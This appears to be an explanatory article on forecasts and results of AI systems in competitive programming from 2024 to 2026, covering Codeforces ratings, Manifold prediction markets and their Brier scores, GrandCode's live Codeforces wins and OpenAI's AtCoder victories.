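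NVIDIA's result doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, because Ultra-CC was a weaker model and had more to gain from a good strategy. It also used up to 760 GPUs at once, and Ficek and colleagues caution that it and the human contestants did not have equal resources. The special last round may not have mattered much. When the team ran the standard five rounds on the same problems after the contest, five runs averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average is only 14 points below the contest score, and the lowest run would have finished just behind Xu.

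## Forecasts of a top Codeforces rating and what happened by 2026

Some forecasters started from o3's 2727 and assumed that AI ratings would keep climbing. They expected AI to top Codeforces by dates that fell months before Ultra-CC outscored the best human at an olympiad in 2026.

Sam Altman was the most prominent person to make such a forecast. Speaking at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, he said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked about millionth in the world among competitive programmers, and that o3 had ranked 175th. He put an internal model at "around 50" and added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning*.

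Moving from 50th place to first means climbing only 49 places, but the gap in rating points is large, since the best human was rated further above o3 than o3 was above the o1 of September 2024. That earlier gain had taken only three months, which makes Altman's forecast more plausible. His forecast can't be scored properly, because he said "maybe" and gave no probability, whereas the prediction markets did.

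### Betting on 3985

One Manifold market asked whether an AI would pass the best human rating, 3985, by 31 December 2025. It would resolve YES if any laboratory announced and verified a higher rating for its model. The rules did not mention live contests, so a simulated rating would apparently have been enough.

| When | Chance of YES | Traders | Mana traded | Brier score if the answer was No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
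| Early January 2025 | 69% | 3 | 72 | 0.95 |
| End of January 2025 | 42% | 6 | 184 | 0.35 |
| April 2025 | 68% | – | – | 0.92 |
| July 2025 | 25% | 25 | 2,269 | 0.13 |

(A Brier score adds up the squared errors of a forecast over all the possible answers, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, always saying 50% scores 0.5.)

These markets are thin. All the trading behind the 69% in early January came to less than 100 mana, Manifold's play money, and the site gave each new user 1,000. The fall to 42% by the end of the month involved at most six people. The price was back at 68% in April, after Altman's talk and OpenAI's paper had come out. They may have caused the rise, but a single trader could also have caused it. The 25% in July deserves a little more weight because 25 people had traded by then.

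A second market, Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, asked for the best AI rating at the end of 2025 and offered seven ranges. In April, with 28 traders, the prices were:

| Range | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 2750 | 1.1% |
| 2750–3000 | 1.3% |
| 3000–3250 | 3% |
| 3250–3500 | 8% |
| 3500–3750 | 9% |
| 3750–4000 | 9% |
| 4000 and above | 69% |

So traders put only about 2% on AI staying below 3000, which was very confident.

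### Where the published ratings stood at the end of 2025

Published ratings had hardly moved. OpenAI reported 2706 for the finished o3 and 2719 for o4-mini, and the higher of two published figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2708. The 2727 from December 2024 was apparently still the highest rating any laboratory had published for a model. If so, the correct range was the lowest one, and the market on 3985 should have resolved No under its own rules.

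The April forecast would then have done very badly. With seven ranges, the Brier score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to range $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the correct range and 0 for the others. The 1.1% on the correct range contributes 0.989², or 0.978. The 69% on the top range contributes 0.476, and the other five add 0.024, for a total of 1.48. The worst possible score is 2. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each range one chance in seven would have scored 0.86.

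The answer was arguably in a higher range, because the market accepted reliable announcements about unreleased models and Altman had announced one that ranked around 50th. If 175th place corresponds to a rating of about 2724, 50th must be higher. But he gave no rating, and it would barely matter for the score: the April forecast gets 1.47 if the answer was 2750–3000 and 1.44 if it was 3000–3250.

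Another market, worded almost exactly like Altman's question, was on whether AI would be the number one competitive coder on Codeforces by the end of 2025. Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, a page that tracks that user's Manifold markets, lists it as resolved, with 47 traders and a probability of 4%. It had the most traders and the lowest probability of any market on these questions.

The lack of higher published ratings isn't good evidence that the models had stopped improving, because OpenAI published no Codeforces rating for the systems behind its 2025 IOI and ICPC results. Traders on the rating markets were betting both on how good the models would get and on whether a laboratory would publish a Codeforces rating, and they probably thought too little about whether one would be published.

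### A cheaper o3, and an agent that had to turn up

Two other markets used Codeforces ratings under different rules, and both ran into trouble with those rules.

The Manifold question *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* required a model to match or beat o3's December scores using an average of at most a million reasoning tokens per question (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Those scores were 2727 on Codeforces, 87.5% on the ARC puzzles and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. According to the description, these targets would not change even if the final o3 scored higher or lower.

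The market had ten traders and resolved YES on 27 December 2025. No model seems to have met the Codeforces condition. The closest later model, o4-mini, was eight points short. The creator did not name a qualifying model. He had first suggested cancelling the market because he had learned that o3 did not use millions of tokens in one attempt, and that the huge figures came from running it 1,024 times and combining the answers. He then chose YES because anything else would "feel unfair to the holders", and conceded that arguably no model had reached the listed scores.

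His reason for saying that o3 itself was cheap enough doesn't hold for Codeforces anyway. OpenAI's rating of 2724 was based on 1,162 attempts at each problem. A limit of a million tokens for all of them would have left about 860 tokens per attempt, which is hardly enough to write out a long program, let alone think about it first. o3 may well pass if only the tokens in a single attempt count, but the rating depended on making all 1,162 attempts.

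The other market, Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, was about what percentage of people on Codeforces the best AI would beat at the end of each year. Its entry conditions were much stricter. The AI had to be a fully automated agent that read the problems and submitted its solutions through Codeforces' own interface. It could use at most $80 of resources per contest, a cap the market's creator set to exclude brute-force systems like AlphaCode. The agent's rating would come from Codeforces or from the median of its last five contests.

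In April 2025 the market probability for the end of that year was 98.2%, so the 11 traders seem to have treated OpenAI's simulated results as good enough. A commenter asked whether problems from before a model's training cut-off would count, and the reply was that ideally only "true participations (non virtual)" should.

On 21 June the creator added that a year would resolve to 0% if nobody could find a qualifying agent on Codeforces. By July the Manifold prices were 45% for 2025, 59% for 2026 and 68% for 2027, although no model had become worse. If traders still thought that a qualifying agent would beat about 98% of people, the 2025 price implied a 46% chance that one would exist, and the 2027 price implied a chance of about 69%. The question, originally about problem-solving, had become one about whether somebody would enter a cheap bot.

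### The jump in 2026, and how far to trust it

In February 2026 Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 728 points above o3's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, give the model's rank as eighth and point out that its rating, like o3's, came from old problems. Google's report was about six weeks too late for the Manifold markets. If Google had published the rating in December, it would have fallen in the 3250–3500 range, and the April forecast would have scored 1.34, still worse than a forecast giving every range equal odds.

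Eighth is also a long way from first. Against someone rated 3985, a contestant rated 3455 finishes ahead about 4.5% of the time.

Other high ratings followed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, has a published rating of 3206. *Solvita* (2026) reports simulated ratings of 3000 or more for models inside an agent loop. For the same kind of models without the loop, it reports ratings between 2700 and 2850, which is roughly o3's level.

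These ratings are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, though. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 2708 in one published table and 2512 in another, a 196-point gap for nominally the same model. Differences in the contests chosen, the number of attempts or the tools could each produce a gap that large.

The choice of contests may matter most. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek v3.1 got a rating of 2070 in Division 2 rounds and 948 in Division 4, the easiest kind. Kimi K2 got about 2390 in Division 1 and 1500 in Division 4. Easier problems can lower a model's rating because the rating depends on who else is in the contest. In an easy round, the other contestants have low ratings and many of them solve nearly everything, so a few failed submissions can put a strong model behind many weaker opponents.

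A single problem can decide the result of a hard round. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 contest on one run and none on another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. More attempts add to the noise. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from three to nine, DeepSeek v3.1's average difference between the best and worst submission order grew from 17 to 70 points.

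Ratings also become harder to estimate as models approach the 4000 that some traders bet on. The method OpenAI used for o3 finds the rating at which a model's expected place equals its actual place. A model that finishes first in every contest has no finite rating under this method, because its expected place gets closer to first as the rating rises but never reaches it. To publish a figure like 4000, a laboratory would need a model that sometimes loses, or an extra assumption about how good the model can be.

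### GrandCode's live contests

Winning real contests avoids that problem. In March 2026 GrandCode, a system from the DeepReinforce team, entered three live Codeforces rounds and came first in all three.

Its main model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with further training. On easy problems, it writes many programs in parallel. On harder ones, a smaller model first proposes a claim about the problem, such as a formula for part of the answer, and the system checks it against a brute-force solution on small random inputs. If they disagree, the smaller model gets the counterexample and tries again. The system includes claims that pass this check in the main model's prompt.

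Another model writes test inputs likely to break the candidate programs, and GrandCode submits a program only if it passes them all. GrandCode's programs passed the site's hidden tests on 42 of 50 Codeforces problems with basic test inputs, 48 with adversarial inputs added, and all 50 once the system could also learn from rejected submissions.

For the hardest problems, GrandCode keeps training during the contest. For each one, it trains a small set of added weights on its attempts at that problem. On the team's own benchmark, this raised the number of top-difficulty problems it solved from 13 to 15 out of 20.

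| Round | Division | Length | All solved after | Score in one account | Score without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | 2:00 | 0:51 | 8,334 | 9,269 |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | 2:30 | 1:41 | 15,008 | 16,511 |
| 1089 | 2 | 2:15 | 0:57 | 9,506 | 11,596 |

The team reported two scores because Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content, and the team knew that suspected AI accounts face removal. For the single-account score, the team held back solutions until human contestants had nearly finished. The higher score adds up what each solution earned when the team submitted it separately, as soon as it was ready. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some penalties for failed attempts may be missing. No problem took more than four attempts, so the missing penalties are at most 150 points per problem. For the nine scored tasks of Round 1088, that is at most 1,350 points, or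 9% of the single-account score.

Round 1088 is the most impressive of the three because it was open to the strongest programmers, while the other two were Division 2 rounds for lower-rated contestants. Li and colleagues use the word "consistently", and one combined round is little evidence of consistently beating every human. But it is a first place in a live contest against that field, which is what Metaculus had asked about for 2024, when its community forecast closed at about 1%.

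The wins did not give GrandCode a meaningful official rating. The team used a different account for each round, so no account had more than one result from these contests. Using multiple accounts also breaks Codeforces rules. In a post, founder MikeMirzayanov insists on one account per person and says that the extra accounts companies use for official posts stay out of rated rounds. He also reports banning a contestant's account and removing it from the ratings.

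No AI seems to have earned an official rating over a series of live rounds, and it's hard to see how one could do so openly under these rules. So nobody has run the clean test that di_z wanted in December 2024, now more because of the site's rules than because of the models' abilities.

### AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, let AI systems compete. Its World Tour Finals include an algorithm contest, where programs are either right or wrong, as on Codeforces, and a heuristic contest, where contestants compete to find the best solution to an optimisation problem that nobody can solve perfectly.

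In July 2025, a Manifold market gave AI a 25% chance of beating the humans at that month's AtCoder finals. An OpenAI model entered the heuristic contest, worked on its own for ten hours and finished second to FakePsyho, a veteran competitor who overtook it near the end. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, OpenAI sponsored the event, but the model competed under the same rules as the humans.

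In December an AI won one of the site's regular heuristic contests. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, entered its ALE-Agent with the organisers' permission. The agent submitted nothing for two hours, then went straight into first place. After competing closely with the eventual runner-up, it led from about two and a half hours in until the end.

OpenAI won both parts of the finals in July 2026. In the algorithm contest, its system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Understanding AI reports FakePsyho's guess that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score in the heuristic contest. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

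This is better evidence of being number one than any simulated rating. The problems were new to everyone, the opponents were among the best in the world, and nobody had to estimate a solving time. Although it was only one event and OpenAI's system could use far more computing power than a person has, the margin in the algorithm contest was nearly two to one.

Borys Minaiev, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 paper, said during the algorithm contest that the system would have failed on most of the five problems six months earlier, in January 2026, just after Altman's deadline. It would therefore have solved two at most, while the human finalists solved three between them. OpenAI had already beaten every university team at the ICPC in September 2025, but it was probably still a few months behind the strongest individual programmers at the end of that year.
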